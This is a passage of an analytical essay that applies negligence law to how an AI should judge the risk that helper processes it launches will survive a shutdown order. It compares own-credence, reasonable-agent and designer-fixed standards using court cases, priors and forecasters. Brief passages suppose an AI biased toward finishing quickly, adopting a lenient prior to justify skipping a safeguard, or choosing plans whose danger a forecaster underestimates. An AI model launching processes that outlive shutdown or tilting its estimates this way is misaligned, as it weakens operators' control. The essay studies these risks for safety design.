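In 1835 a man named Menlove had a haystack near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages that his neighbour Vaughan owned. According to the report of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), people disagreed about whether the hay's condition might cause a fire, but Menlove heard repeated warnings over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he answered that "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the hay as a precaution, but this may have made things worse. The stack heated up and burst into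 flames, which spread through his barn and stables and destroyed the cottages.

The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to use the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, because low intelligence is a misfortune and not a fault. They added that nobody can define "ordinary prudence" when people's faculties vary so much.

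The defendant's lawyers were asking for something close to the own-credence standard, and the court refused. Chief Justice Tindal said that a rule tied to each person's judgment would be no rule at all, because it would vary as much as the length of people's feet. He also relied on the principle that people must use their property without injuring anyone else's. He answered the objection that the prudent-man test was too vague by pointing out that juries had long managed to apply it to people who borrow goods.

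Menlove might have been found liable even under a standard based on his own beliefs. Another judge thought his remark about chancing it showed that he had his insurance in mind. If so, he understood the risk and took it because someone else would cover part of his loss. The court's rule makes a difference for the man his lawyers described, who honestly thinks his hay is safe.

### Holmes's defence of the external standard

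Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, defended the rule in *The Common Law* (1881), which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* excerpts. Holmes imagined a defendant who testifies that he carefully considered what a prudent man would do and then acted on his best judgment. Jurors who believed him would have to clear him of any personal moral failing. But the judge would tell them that his own opinion doesn't settle the question and that they must decide whether his conduct was prudent.

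Holmes gave two reasons for judging people by a common standard instead of by their own abilities. One is that nobody can accurately measure another person's powers. The other, which he found more satisfactory, is that people who live together need a certain average of conduct from each other. Heaven may make allowances for a man born hasty and awkward, Holmes wrote, but his slips trouble his neighbours as much as if they came from guilty neglect.

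Holmes's standard is ex ante because it depends only on the danger that a prudent person would have foreseen. Luck therefore affects who has to pay but not who was careless.

He also expected specific rules to replace the vague prudent-person test once courts had seen a danger often enough to name the precaution it calls for. "Always attach a relay to a helper" would be such a rule, and a court applying it would not need to consider anyone's probabilities. The prudent-person test would still apply to cases that no rule covers yet.

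### The test today

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American tort law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, people are negligent if they do not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main factors are the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm, and the burden of precautions.

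Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, reads this as a version in words of a formula by Judge Learned Hand. In 1947 Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was partly at fault for the barge's sinking, because the attendant had been away for 21 hours when it broke loose. His formula compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

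failing to take the precaution is negligent if B < P × L

Zipursky points out that section 3 replaces Hand's probability and loss with *foreseeable* likelihood and *foreseeable* severity. Jurors therefore use the figures a reasonable person would have had, not the defendant's own estimate or figures known only in hindsight. A defendant can be negligent without having noticed the risk. Reasonable care can include finding out how likely the harm is, so the evidence used to judge the risk may include things the defendant never looked up. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's doctor, who didn't read the drug warnings, would be negligent under this test.

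Foreseeability also protects defendants. CALI's *Negligence* reprints *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), in which a plug on a water main sprang a leak during an exceptionally severe frost and flooded a house. The equipment had worked well for 25 years. The court held that a reasonable man plans for the temperatures of ordinary years, so the company was not negligent. The company could judge what to expect from past winters, as the AI could from its log of 40 launches. But 3 survivals in 40 launches are too many to dismiss as freak events, and a reasonable person reading the log would expect more survivals.

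Under Hand's formula, the choice between standards matters most when precautions are burdensome. Suppose a helper that survives a shutdown order does 100 units of harm. Going by the blame differences worked out earlier, a relay prevents an expected 1 unit of harm on the AI's own credence, 8.5 on the uniform prior and 15.4 on the designer's prior. If the relay imposed a burden of 3 units, the AI could skip it on its own credence but not on the other two standards. However, the helper example assumes that a relay imposes almost no burden, so Hand's formula would require it on every standard, even at a credence of 0.02. The limit of 0.05 permits the AI to take a small, easily avoidable risk that a negligence court would not allow.

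### Facts, common knowledge and inferences

When jurors decide that someone "should have known" of a danger, they may be holding that person to a standard of attention, knowledge or judgment that the person did not actually meet. The Wisconsin Supreme Court separated these three standards in *Osborne v. Montgomery* (1931), a case about a driver whose car door hit a 13-year-old on a bicycle. The jury instruction the court proposed, quoted in Hackett's *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin*, requires people to consider the circumstances a prudent person would consider, to have the knowledge an ordinary person has, and to use the judgment that reasonably intelligent people use.

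The circumstances are facts about the particular occasion, such as a boy on a bicycle coming up beside the car. In a later Wisconsin case, the trial judge told jurors that a person who looks but misses a danger a prudent person would have seen is as negligent as one who never looked. That instruction fits the AI that misread its log. The AI was excused under tracing because it had made no earlier bad choice, but negligence law doesn't require one.

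Negligence law expects people to already have general, common knowledge. Tindal thought it well known that badly stacked hay ferments and catches fire. A 1965 comment to *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* requires people who create certain dangers to know the habits of people and animals and the normal operation of natural forces in the area. In *Smith v. Sneller* (1942), which appears in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a nearly blind salesman fell into a trench in a Philadelphia pavement. The court treated him as knowing that city pavements often have obstructions. Similarly, an AI that starts helpers could be expected to know that a process can keep running after the program that launched it has ended.

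A person can have the facts and the general knowledge and still draw the wrong conclusion, as the drunk driver did. Menlove had heard five weeks of warnings and, if he was honest, still thought his hay was safe. An AI that counted the 3 survivors correctly and still settled on 0.02 for no good reason would be making the same kind of mistake.

A designer would have to fix each of these failures differently. A second program can recount the log, and a sentence in the AI's instructions can tell it that helpers sometimes outlive their parents. Neither would stop the AI from drawing a bad inference. To prevent that, the designer has to decide how to estimate a probability from 3 survivals in 40.

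### Where the standard bends

Under section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a child has to be as careful as a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and a child under five cannot be negligent. A child who does something dangerous that usually only adults do is held to the adult standard instead. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), a 12-year-old drove a motorboat across a woman's fishing line. The line ran out, her reel broke apart, and a piece injured her eye. The Minnesota Supreme Court applied the adult standard because people who see a boat coming can't tell whether a child is driving it, and usually couldn't protect themselves even if they knew.

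Section 11 compares people who have a physical disability with a reasonably careful person who has the same disability. This can demand more of them as well as less. The salesman in *Smith v. Sneller* lost because he was walking without a cane, a dog or a companion. Ten years later, in *Davis v. Feinstein*, a blind man who had used his cane properly fell into an open cellar and won. The court said he didn't have to discover everything a sighted person would, but he had to make a reasonable effort to compensate for his blindness. Similarly, an AI that can't fit a million-line log into its working memory wouldn't be expected to read it all at once, but it could be expected to run a program to count the survivors.

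Adults get no such allowance for poor judgment. In *Creasy v. Rusk* (2000), the Indiana Supreme Court described the generally accepted rule that courts ignore an adult's mental disability and make no allowance for lack of intelligence or ignorance. Beginners get no allowance either. A Michigan court held an unlicensed pupil on a driving course to the same standard as licensed drivers. The exception is a claim by the driving instructor, who knew the pupil was a beginner.

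Holmes explained the difference by saying that courts excuse a person for not taking a precaution when everyone can recognise that a distinct defect made it impossible. That explains blindness cases, but many physical disabilities are invisible, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Some courts accept mental incapacity as an excuse in limited cases. In *Breunig v. American Family Insurance* (1970), the driver, Erma Veith, believed that God had taken hold of her steering wheel. She accelerated towards a truck because she thought she could fly, as Batman does. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that a sudden delusion could excuse a driver, as a heart attack could, if she had no warning of it. It upheld the verdict against Veith because she had been having visions for some time, and the jury could conclude that she had been warned. This is another example of tracing, which can't establish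 blame for a mistake that had no warning signs.

### People who know more than most

Under Section 12 of the *Restatement (Third)*, jurors may consider a person's unusual skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances when they decide whether that person was reasonably careful. The Wisconsin Supreme Court applied this idea in *Ronald J. Dakter v. Dale L. Cavallino* (2015). Cavallino, who had driven semi-trailer trucks for 31 years, collided with a car that was turning left at a junction in wet weather. An expert testified that an empty trailer like his takes longer to stop, and that he should have slowed by a third on the wet road but had not. The trial judge told jurors to compare him with a reasonable semi-truck driver. They found him 65% at fault and assessed the other driver's damages at about $1.1 million.

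Cavallino argued that this instruction held him to a higher standard than other motorists. Justice Abrahamson, writing for the majority, disagreed. Everyone owes ordinary care, but a reasonable person uses what they know, so what counts as ordinary care depends on what a person knows. Hackett replies that the rule still, in effect, raises the standard. A speed that is careful for most drivers may be careless for someone who knows how a truck behaves.

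The blame difference makes Abrahamson's distinction easier to see. Hackett is right that the AI's extra knowledge can change the verdict, because it would change the probability of survival, but the limit would stay at 0.05 for everybody.

The judges who agreed on the result disagreed about the rule. Chief Justice Roggensack thought the instruction was wrong, though harmless, because all drivers share the same road and owe the same care. Justice Ziegler thought it was right only because Cavallino was driving a truck at the time. The official comment on section 12 is also less generous to plaintiffs than Abrahamson's opinion. When two motorists collide and one turns out to be a professional driver, the comment calls that a "fortuity" as far as the other is concerned. As Open Casebook explains, the comment would count expertise when the activity is distinctively dangerous or when someone has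 reasonably relied on it. The worry is that extra liability would discourage people from becoming experts. Courts are still asking Abrahamson's question. In *Robin Stanley v. Sierra Pacific Land & Timber* (2025), another collision case, Judge Veljacic of the Washington Court of Appeals found a factual dispute over what a reasonable semitruck driver with the same knowledge would have done.

Section 12 counts knowledge and skill, which are not the same as belief. In the earlier example, the AI's log showed no survivors in 40 launches, but the AI gave its helper an even chance of surviving. If it had read the host machine's settings and found that the machine often ignores stop signals, a court could hold it to that knowledge. If its estimate was just pessimistic, section 12 would make no difference, and launching without a relay would count as reasonable.

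### Rules that depend on actual belief

Other parts of the law do depend on what the defendant actually thought. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state criminal laws, uses awareness of risk to distinguish recklessness from negligence. Reckless people consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while negligent people should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Both require a gross departure from the proper standard of conduct, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. When the definition of a crime doesn't mention a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness.

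Under recklessness, much as under the own-credence standard, the defendant's awareness determines which risks count, and the law decides which of those risks are unacceptable. If the risk the AI knows about is too small to make it reckless, it could still be careless for failing to see the larger risk in its log.

A test of actual belief can also be the stricter one, as the US Supreme Court showed in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Government health programmes paid pharmacies based on their "usual and customary" prices. Whistleblowers alleged that two chains, SuperValu and Safeway, sold drugs to many customers at a discount but reported their higher list prices, believing these reports were false. The False Claims Act punishes people who "knowingly" submit false claims, including those who act in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth.

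A federal appeals court had ruled for the pharmacies because someone could reasonably have read the phrase "usual and customary" as allowing the higher prices. The court held that the pharmacies' own beliefs didn't matter. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that what the pharmacies thought when they submitted the claims did matter, and that they couldn't escape liability by pointing to an innocent interpretation that someone else might have held.

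The case shows that a purely objective test can miss what a defendant actually believed. The gloomy AI with the clean log is in the same position the pharmacies were allegedly in. But the Court was interpreting a fraud statute, and fraud has always depended on what the speaker believes, so the case doesn't show that belief should determine liability for accidents.

### Which beliefs does the reasonable person share?

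Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009, written with Stephen Morse) that there is no principled way to choose which of the defendant's beliefs the reasonable person in a negligence case should share. A reasonable person who knew all the facts would know whether harm was coming, so everyone who caused harm would fall short of the standard. But if the reasonable person had exactly the defendant's beliefs, they would see no more danger than the defendant did. The reasonable person therefore has to share some of the defendant's beliefs and not others.

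"A reasonable agent in the AI's position" could describe any of three agents, and the case of the misreading AI shows how much depends on which one is meant. If the reasonable agent shares the AI's belief that all 40 helpers stopped, the blame difference is 0.014, which is within the limit. If it has the correct count, the difference is 0.085, which rules out the launch. If it also knows everything about the host machine, it may be able to tell that this helper will certainly survive, or that it will certainly stop.

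The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already suggested an answer in *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility* (1961), a defence of punishing some negligence. Hart would ask first whether the accused failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and then whether the accused, with their own capacities, could have taken them. On this approach, the accused can rely on a mistaken belief unless they had the ability to avoid it.

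Alexander and Ferzan don't accept that this makes the negligent person culpable. Someone who has overlooked a danger has nothing in mind that would prompt them to look again, so saying that they "could have" noticed it doesn't identify a wrong choice they made. That is a serious objection to sending them to prison. Hart's answer is better against the charge that the line is arbitrary, but it is incomplete, because someone would still have to decide whether a model that counts the log correctly in 30 runs out of 100 is able to count it.

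That may be good enough for a decision rule. Speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too, but drivers can follow them because somebody has fixed a number and posted it. The AI's designer would have to specify the evidence set just as openly, because telling the AI to be "reasonable" would leave it free to choose between 0.014 and 0.085.

### Which of the courts' reasons apply to an AI?

Some of the reasons for an objective standard come from a court's task of deciding whether a loss stays with the victim or moves to someone else. *Breunig* lists one such reason, that of two innocent people, the one who caused a loss should bear it. An AI deciding whether to attach a relay has no loss to allocate, so this reason doesn't apply.

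Deterrence is another reason that mostly doesn't apply to an AI. The threat of damages gives people a reason to take care, and the court in *Breunig* mentions the hope that it will lead those with an interest in an insane person's estate to restrain them. A designer can write a limit into an AI's decision rule without threatening it. Liability may still give the company that builds the AI a reason to include such a limit, and Abungu (2026) proposes relaxing the foreseeability requirement in favour of people whom autonomous AI agents injure. But that proposal concerns who should pay after an accident, not which probabilities the AI should use beforehand.

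The problem of proof is harder to classify. Holmes doubted that anyone could measure another person's powers, and courts have feared that defendants would fake insanity to avoid paying damages. An AI doesn't have to prove its credence to itself, but its designer may want to check that the credence used in the calculation is the one the AI actually holds. How much this problem matters for an AI depends on whether anyone can measure its actual credence.

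Holmes's point about the neighbours applies fully here, because a helper that ignores a shutdown order does the same damage whether or not the AI's misjudgment of the risk was honest. Like the woman in the fishing boat, the operator can't easily guard against a misjudgment. In *Negligence and Accommodation*, the legal scholar Avihay Dorfman (2017) finds that courts generally hold defendants to a fixed amount of care but judge plaintiffs by a more subjective measure. An AI that starts a helper is in the defendant's position, because other people bear most of the risk.

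Tindal's complaint about variable judgment also applies to AI models. Under the own-credence standard, two versions of a model could read the same log, reach credences of 0.02 and 0.09, and treat the same launch differently. An operator running both couldn't predict which helpers would have relays. Menlove was also insured, and people who wouldn't bear the full loss from a risk have a motive to think it small. An AI rewarded in training for finishing jobs quickly could develop a similar bias.

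These reasons favour an external standard, but in Menlove's case a jury decided what a prudent man would have thought. If Menlove had asked himself the same question before the stack burned, he might well have concluded that a prudent man would take the risk.

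## What would a reasonable agent in the AI's place believe?

The helper example's result of 0.095 under the reasonable-agent standard depends on the assumptions that the agent counts the log correctly, knows nothing about helpers apart from those 40 launches, does one short calculation and starts from the uniform prior. Anyone who uses the standard must choose whom to compare the AI with, what that comparator knows, how well and how long it can reason, and which prior it starts from. Courts can leave much of this to a jury after the event, but an AI needs the answers before it acts.

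### Whom to compare the AI with

When people judge each other, they seem to base the reasonable person on the defendant. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, in *How to make a reasonable person*, found that participants kept the defendant's normal attributes when they imagined a reasonable person. That works for a driver, because everyone has a rough idea of what a normal driver is like. It helps less with a program, because what is routine for software can be astonishing in a person, such as reading a million lines in a few seconds.

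The most familiar comparison is with a careful human. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that AI systems now work in areas where human behaviour has set the norm, so the test American law applies to human behaviour offers useful guidelines for AI. A careful engineer would do well with a log of 40 lines, because she would see the three survivors and expect about one helper in thirteen to survive. Given four million lines, she would probably read a sample, and the AI could do better.

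Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks a purely human benchmark would be too lenient. But comparing an AI only with other AIs is often impossible, because too few of them do the same job. Diamantis therefore pools the two groups. Under this test, an AI is negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all humans and AIs engaged in the same activity. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, lists this test among several ways existing tort law could handle AI without being redesigned.

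combined rate = (injuries by humans + injuries by AIs) / (total activity of both)

Suppose people start 9,000 helpers without relays in a year and 4% of them survive a shutdown order, while AIs start 1,000 and 8% survive. If we treat each survival as an injury, the combined rate is (360 + 80)/10,000, or 4.4%. An AI whose helpers survive 7.5% of the time, as in the log, is negligent. If AIs take over most of the work, so that people start 1,000 helpers and AIs start 9,000 with the same survival rates, the combined rate becomes (40 + 720)/10,000, or 7.6%, and the same AI is not negligent. Diamantis expects the standard to become stricter for AI as algorithms improve and spread. That would happen if AIs were the safer group, but the standard would become looser if they were the more dangerous one.

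Diamantis's test is also based on outcomes rather than beliefs. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, he said that a company whose self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone would escape liability if the AI caused fewer accidents than the baseline.

That may be a sensible way to decide who pays, because luck averages out over millions of miles and the accident rate shows whether the AI made the roads safer. But the rate doesn't show what an AI should believe about its next launch. An AI with an excellent record could skip the relay on a machine it knew would ignore stop signals and still count as reasonable under the test. Another AI could estimate every risk correctly and fail the test after a run of bad luck. To turn the test into a standard for beliefs, we would have to compare forecasts instead of injuries, asking whether the AI's probabilities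 came as close to what happened as those of people and other AIs who forecast the same launches.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doubts that such baselines can work for general-purpose models. If nearly all competent doctors use one model to diagnose an illness, a court that compares the model's error rate with theirs is comparing the model with itself. Other tasks have no natural human comparison group. Ramakrishnan's example is a general home assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down. Engineers also start helper processes, so that task is a less extreme case, but a designer would still need records of how often the engineers' processes survive.

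Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should ask whether the developer, rather than the model, behaved reasonably. Two other proposals from 2026 also judge people, although their names suggest otherwise. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers. Developers would have to build systems that ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show users how uncertain their recommendations are, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goals, and keep tamper-evident logs. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, come closer to examining what an AI believed. They treat its "predictive processing" as a stand-in for foresight, for example when an AI deploys subordinate agents that copy protected material on a large scale. But they examine the AI after the harm has happened, in order to trace fault to developers, deployers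 and users.

Yao's confirmation rule would suit the helper example well, because a human could then decide about the relay. The question about belief would remain, however, because the AI would still have to recognise which launches are high-risk, and launching a helper with a 2% chance of outliving a shutdown order may not seem high-risk.

A designer could also use a careful developer as the comparator, and ask what the people who built the AI would expect if they were making this launch. They might have records from thousands of customers' machines but know nothing about this one. Their estimate would differ from an engineer's mainly because they know different things, so the choice of comparator matters less once the designer has specified what evidence the comparator has.

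### What counts as the AI's evidence

The easiest part of the evidence set is the AI's input, meaning the text and files available to it while it works. This includes the whole log, even the three survivors that the misreading AI overlooked.

Training data is much harder to classify. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicts an enormous body of text well. Some of that text probably explains that a process can keep running after its parent has ended. But the model doesn't keep the documents, so it can't reopen them. It may give the fact in answer to one wording of a question but not another.

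If the evidence set included everything in the training data, the AI would be expected to remember perfectly more text than anyone could read. Including only what influenced this decision would give an excuse to an AI that never considered the danger. Testing the model in advance might be a workable compromise. Its developers could ask in twenty different wordings whether a helper can outlive its parent, and count the fact as known if the model nearly always answers correctly, though they would still have to choose the pass mark.

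"Its evidence" is unclear for a trained model for a deeper reason, which is that training produces the model's evidence and its prior together. With a person, we can often separate the two. An engineer might expect helpers to stop, then read the log and change her mind. In a model, the same weights contain whatever it has learned about helpers and any general tendency to expect good outcomes. If the model gives a survival probability of 0.02 before it sees the log, nobody can list the observations behind that figure or say how many observed launches it is equivalent to.

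The training data might even have included a copy of the log. Adding the log to the model's starting point would then count the same 40 launches twice. Someone who started from Beta(1, 99) and made that mistake would get (1 + 6)/(100 + 80), or about 0.039, instead of 4/140, or about 0.029.

Judging an AI that could have looked something up requires deciding how hard it should have looked. Company law sets a demanding standard. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the duty of care measures a director against what a reasonable director with the available information systems would have detected. Under this standard, a director who never opened the monitoring dashboard can't plead ignorance of what it showed.

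An AI can often check things quickly, and a single check can matter more than the whole log. Suppose helpers without relays survive with probability 0.9 on machines that ignore stop signals and 0.01 on all others. An overall probability of 0.095 then implies that roughly one machine in ten ignores the signals. If the AI reads the machine's settings before launching, its blame difference for skipping the relay becomes either 0.89 or 0. It then knows which machines need the relay and can safely skip it on the others, about nine in ten.

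Reading one setting takes a moment, so a reasonable agent would do it. The AI could also read the operating system's manual, ask the operator, or launch a harmless test helper and try to stop it. At some point more checking would take more effort than the relay. A designer can avoid arguments about where that point lies by listing the sources the AI must consult before a launch.

The AI's sources may be wrong. Ramakrishnan describes a model that tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because a database supplied by its developer lists it as edible. Deciding whether the model was negligent would mean asking whether it should have distrusted its developer. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer might escape liability because the model had good reason to trust the database. But whether the AI should have distrusted its source is the right question to ask about the AI under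 a rule that it applies before acting. If it had every reason to trust the log, a reasonable agent would have trusted it too, and the remedy is to improve the log.

In another of Ramakrishnan's cases, one chatbot learns something alarming about a user, and a second chatbot from the same company answers the user a week later without that knowledge. Ramakrishnan thinks the company's liability shouldn't depend on which chatbot the user consulted. But an AI deciding whether to launch a helper can't use what another copy has learned unless somebody has let the copies read each other's notes. Without that access, it doesn't make sense to treat every copy's knowledge as shared evidence.

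### How well and how long the agent reasons

The AI's input already supports some conclusions that take work to extract. Suppose each line of the log also records the machine's operating system, and all three surviving helpers were among the five launched on an old version. None of the 35 helpers on newer machines survived. From the uniform prior, the probability of survival is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 0.571, on an old machine and 1/37, or about 0.027, on a newer one. The blame differences are 0.561 and 0.017, so under the limit of 0.05 the AI may skip the relay on newer machines but not on old ones. An agent that only counted the survivors, without checking the operating system, would attach a relay on every machine.

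Finding this pattern requires no new information, only more thought. Standard probability theory doesn't help us decide how much thought to expect, because it describes an agent that has already worked out everything its evidence implies. Such an agent would be a poor model for the standard. If the AI's input contained the helper's source code and the host's full configuration, an agent with unlimited computation could often determine whether the helper would stop. The reasonable agent would then assign survival a probability of 0 or 1, and an AI could be to blame for not doing a calculation that would take a century.

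At the other extreme, a reasonable agent with exactly the AI's abilities and time would make the same mistakes, so the standard would be equivalent to the own-credence standard.

The designer could set an intermediate standard by running the same model several times and defining the reasonable belief as the one the majority of runs reach. If a model counts the survivors correctly in 70% of its runs, and the runs are independent, a majority of eleven runs gives the right count about 92% of the time. The method makes things worse when the model is usually wrong. If it counts correctly in only 30% of runs and makes the same mistake in all the others, the majority of eleven is right about 8% of the time. Runs of one model are also unlikely to be fully independent, since whatever confused it once may confuse it again.

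Another option is to specify the reasonable agent's tools and time limit. For example, an agent with one minute and the ability to run ordinary programs over the log would count correctly and probably sort the launches by operating system, but it would not attempt a formal analysis of the source code. The limit could be longer for more dangerous launches.

Comparing the AI with the best model available would be stricter, but the standard would then change with every release. Similarly, *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the standard of competent professional practice shifts as a profession adopts a new tool. For an AI that is already running, a launch within the limit in March could exceed it in June, although neither the AI nor its log has changed. A designer can prevent this by naming a particular model and version as the comparator, but that standard will slowly go out of date.

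### Which prior the agent starts from

Two agents can have the same evidence and make no mistakes in reasoning, and still disagree because they started with different beliefs. Philosophers dispute whether both can be rational. According to uniqueness, any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given claim, so at least one agent is not rational. According to permissivism, some evidence allows more than one credence.

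Each prior below is equivalent to having seen one imaginary helper survive and some number of others stop. The priors differ only in that number.

| Prior | Survival probability before the log | Survival probability after the log | Blame difference | Launch without relay, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.085 | ruled out |
| Beta(1, 19) | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.057 | ruled out |
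| Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.019 | permitted |

The verdict changes between Beta(1, 25) and Beta(1, 26). An agent may skip the relay if it expected fewer than about one helper in 27 to survive and gave that expectation the weight of at least 27 launches.

The philosopher Roger White defends uniqueness by arguing that if the evidence permitted either of two opposite beliefs, you might as well take a pill that gives you one of them at random, which doesn't seem like a good way to find the truth. Miriam Schoenfield, defending permissivism, replies that people already have standards for weighing evidence and think their own are more likely than others to lead to the truth, so they have a reason to refuse the pill. Her reply may well be right about people, but it doesn't help a designer who has yet to give the reasonable agent any standards. It also doesn't help much if the AI makes the choice,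 because an AI that wants to finish quickly could adopt Beta(1, 99) and claim that the evidence permits it.

Uniqueness would remove that freedom if its defenders could say which prior is right. The usual candidates try to represent complete ignorance. One is the uniform prior, but a prior that is uniform over survival rates is not uniform over the odds of survival, and it isn't obvious why rates should be the scale to use. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that gives the same answer on any scale. For a yes-or-no event it yields Beta(½, ½), and updating on the log then gives 3.5/41, or about 0.085. A third candidate adds no imaginary launches and keeps the raw frequency of 0.075. All three rule out the launch, so choosing among them makes no practical difference.

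But a reasonable agent knows that most programs stop when told to, which is a reason to start well below 0.50 for a helper's survival. Beta(1, 19) could summarise experience in which about one similar process in 20 survived, and Beta(1, 99) experience in which one in 100 did. Part of the dispute about priors is therefore about which evidence to use. Two engineers who pooled their experience of earlier helpers might have little left to disagree about, though they could still disagree about which earlier processes are similar enough to count.

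The log provides a little evidence about which prior to use. A log with exactly 3 survivors in 40 had a prior probability of about 0.103 under Beta(1, 19), 0.024 under the uniform prior and 0.016 under Beta(1, 99). The log therefore favours Beta(1, 19) over Beta(1, 99) by about six to one, but it hardly separates the uniform prior from Beta(1, 99). An agent that gave the three priors equal weight and then updated on the log would end up at about 0.067, which rules out the launch. However, the selection of these three priors and the equal weights are also choices about where to start.

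More data would shrink the problem. If the log covered 400 launches with 30 survivors, the three priors would lead to estimates of 0.077, 0.074 and 0.062, all of which would rule out the launch. The prior matters most when evidence is scarce, as it normally is with a new kind of machine or failure.

If permissivism is true, the reasonable-agent standard allows a range of priors, and the designer needs a rule for using it. A lenient rule, like the appeals court's in the pharmacy case, permits a launch if launching would be acceptable on at least one reasonable prior. It might even let the AI keep its credence of 0.02, which someone who started from Beta(1, 159) would reach after updating on the log. A strict rule forbids a launch if launching would be unacceptable on at least one reasonable prior. Both rules need a limit on which priors count as reasonable, because otherwise someone could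 find a prior to justify almost any verdict. A designer who chooses a prior because it is safe has switched to the designer-fixed standard.

### Who or what could supply the answer?

Once the four choices are written down, somebody or something still has to produce a probability for each launch. The traditional method is to ask people, but they are slow and may answer a different question from the one asked. The legal scholar Christopher Jaeger gave participants short accounts of accidents in which someone had skipped a precaution. He varied how many other people take the precaution and whether it was worth its cost, and combined the participants' verdicts and confidence into a 21-point negligence score. The score was 4.98 points higher when 90% of people took the precaution than when 10% did. It differed by only 1.1 points depending on whether the precaution was worth its cost, which was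 not statistically significant (p = 0.134).

If few operators attach relays, human judges may call it reasonable to skip one, whatever the log shows. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. A designer could reduce the influence of common practice by asking the judges only how likely the helper is to survive, then applying the limit to their estimate. The judges could not do this for thousands of launches a day, so they would have to work through typical cases in advance.

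A language model could answer this question immediately by predicting what people would find reasonable. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested such predictions by repeating Jaeger's experiment on seven models. Each judgment came from a separate session so that a model couldn't adjust its answers to look consistent. In half the trials, the model played a person with a given age, politics and personality. The 5,529 usable answers showed the same pattern as people's answers. Common practice moved the negligence score by 9.71 points, while cost moved it by 4.41. Practice mattered more than cost in every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

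However, the effects were the wrong size. With personas, common practice affected the models' judgments about twice as much as people's, and cost affected them about four times as much. Arbel designed the method mainly to test whether models shift in the same direction as people, and recommends limiting its use accordingly. But a blame limit depends on the size of the shift, so a model that correctly rates a missing relay as worse on an old machine, but doubles the difference, can put a launch on the wrong side of 0.05.

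Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about legally reasonable amounts, such as how much notice a landlord should give. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers were fairly close to the human ones overall, but some of the gaps matter for safety. People's median answer was that a car manufacturer should reasonably spend 15% of its profits on additional safety features, while the models' median was 5%. People put the chance that a company found liable for pollution would pollute again at 50%, and models put it at 30%. If models are similarly optimistic about helpers, a standard built from their answers would permit too many launches. The models' answers also resembled those of white, male, older and more educated respondents slightly more than those of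 other people.

Even a perfect prediction of human judgment would repeat the human habit of deferring to common practice. In the helper example, it would make more sense to ask several models directly for the probability of survival and take the median, which protects against a single model misreading the log. The median offers much less protection against errors that the models share, and they may share many. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the models' answers usually varied less than people's. Most models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord.

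Shared errors can make agreement among models much weaker evidence. If the errors of n models are all equally variable and each pair has correlation ρ, then by a standard formula their average is as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. With 26 models and a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.6, so 26 models that agree on an estimate of 0.02 may be little better evidence than one or two.

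The remaining option is a separate forecasting model, trained on the records of past launches and tested for calibration. If it gives many helpers a 0.06 probability of surviving, about 6% of them should survive. A developer can check this against the facts, unlike a judgment of reasonableness.

Calibration alone is too weak a test. In the log that recorded operating systems, a forecaster that gave every launch 0.075 would be perfectly calibrated, because 3 helpers in 40 survived, but it would be useless for telling old machines from new ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.069 on that log, while a forecaster that gave 0.6 to launches on old machines and 0 to the rest would score 0.030.

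Checking forecasts near the limit also takes a lot of data. With the relay's 0.01 subtracted, the verdict changes at a survival probability of 0.06. To measure a rate of 0.06 to within one percentage point with about 95% confidence, a developer needs some 2,250 launches without relays. Those launches become scarce once the rule is in force, because the AI attaches a relay whenever the forecast is too high. Nobody then learns whether the helper would have stopped without one, so an overestimate can persist indefinitely. Developers discover underestimates only when helpers ignore shutdown orders. An AI that can search through many plans may also choose ones whose danger the forecaster underestimates.

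Still, a forecaster can meet the four requirements more openly than a jury or panel can. Its developer can publish the comparator's abilities, the sources it reads, its time limit and its prior, and an operator can rerun it and get the same answer. But the developer has then chosen nearly everything that determines the belief, so calling the result the view of a reasonable agent adds little.

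## Can the designer fix the beliefs in advance?

Under the designer-fixed standard, the designer openly makes the choices that a forecaster's developer would make anyway. The designer can make all of them or leave some to the AI.

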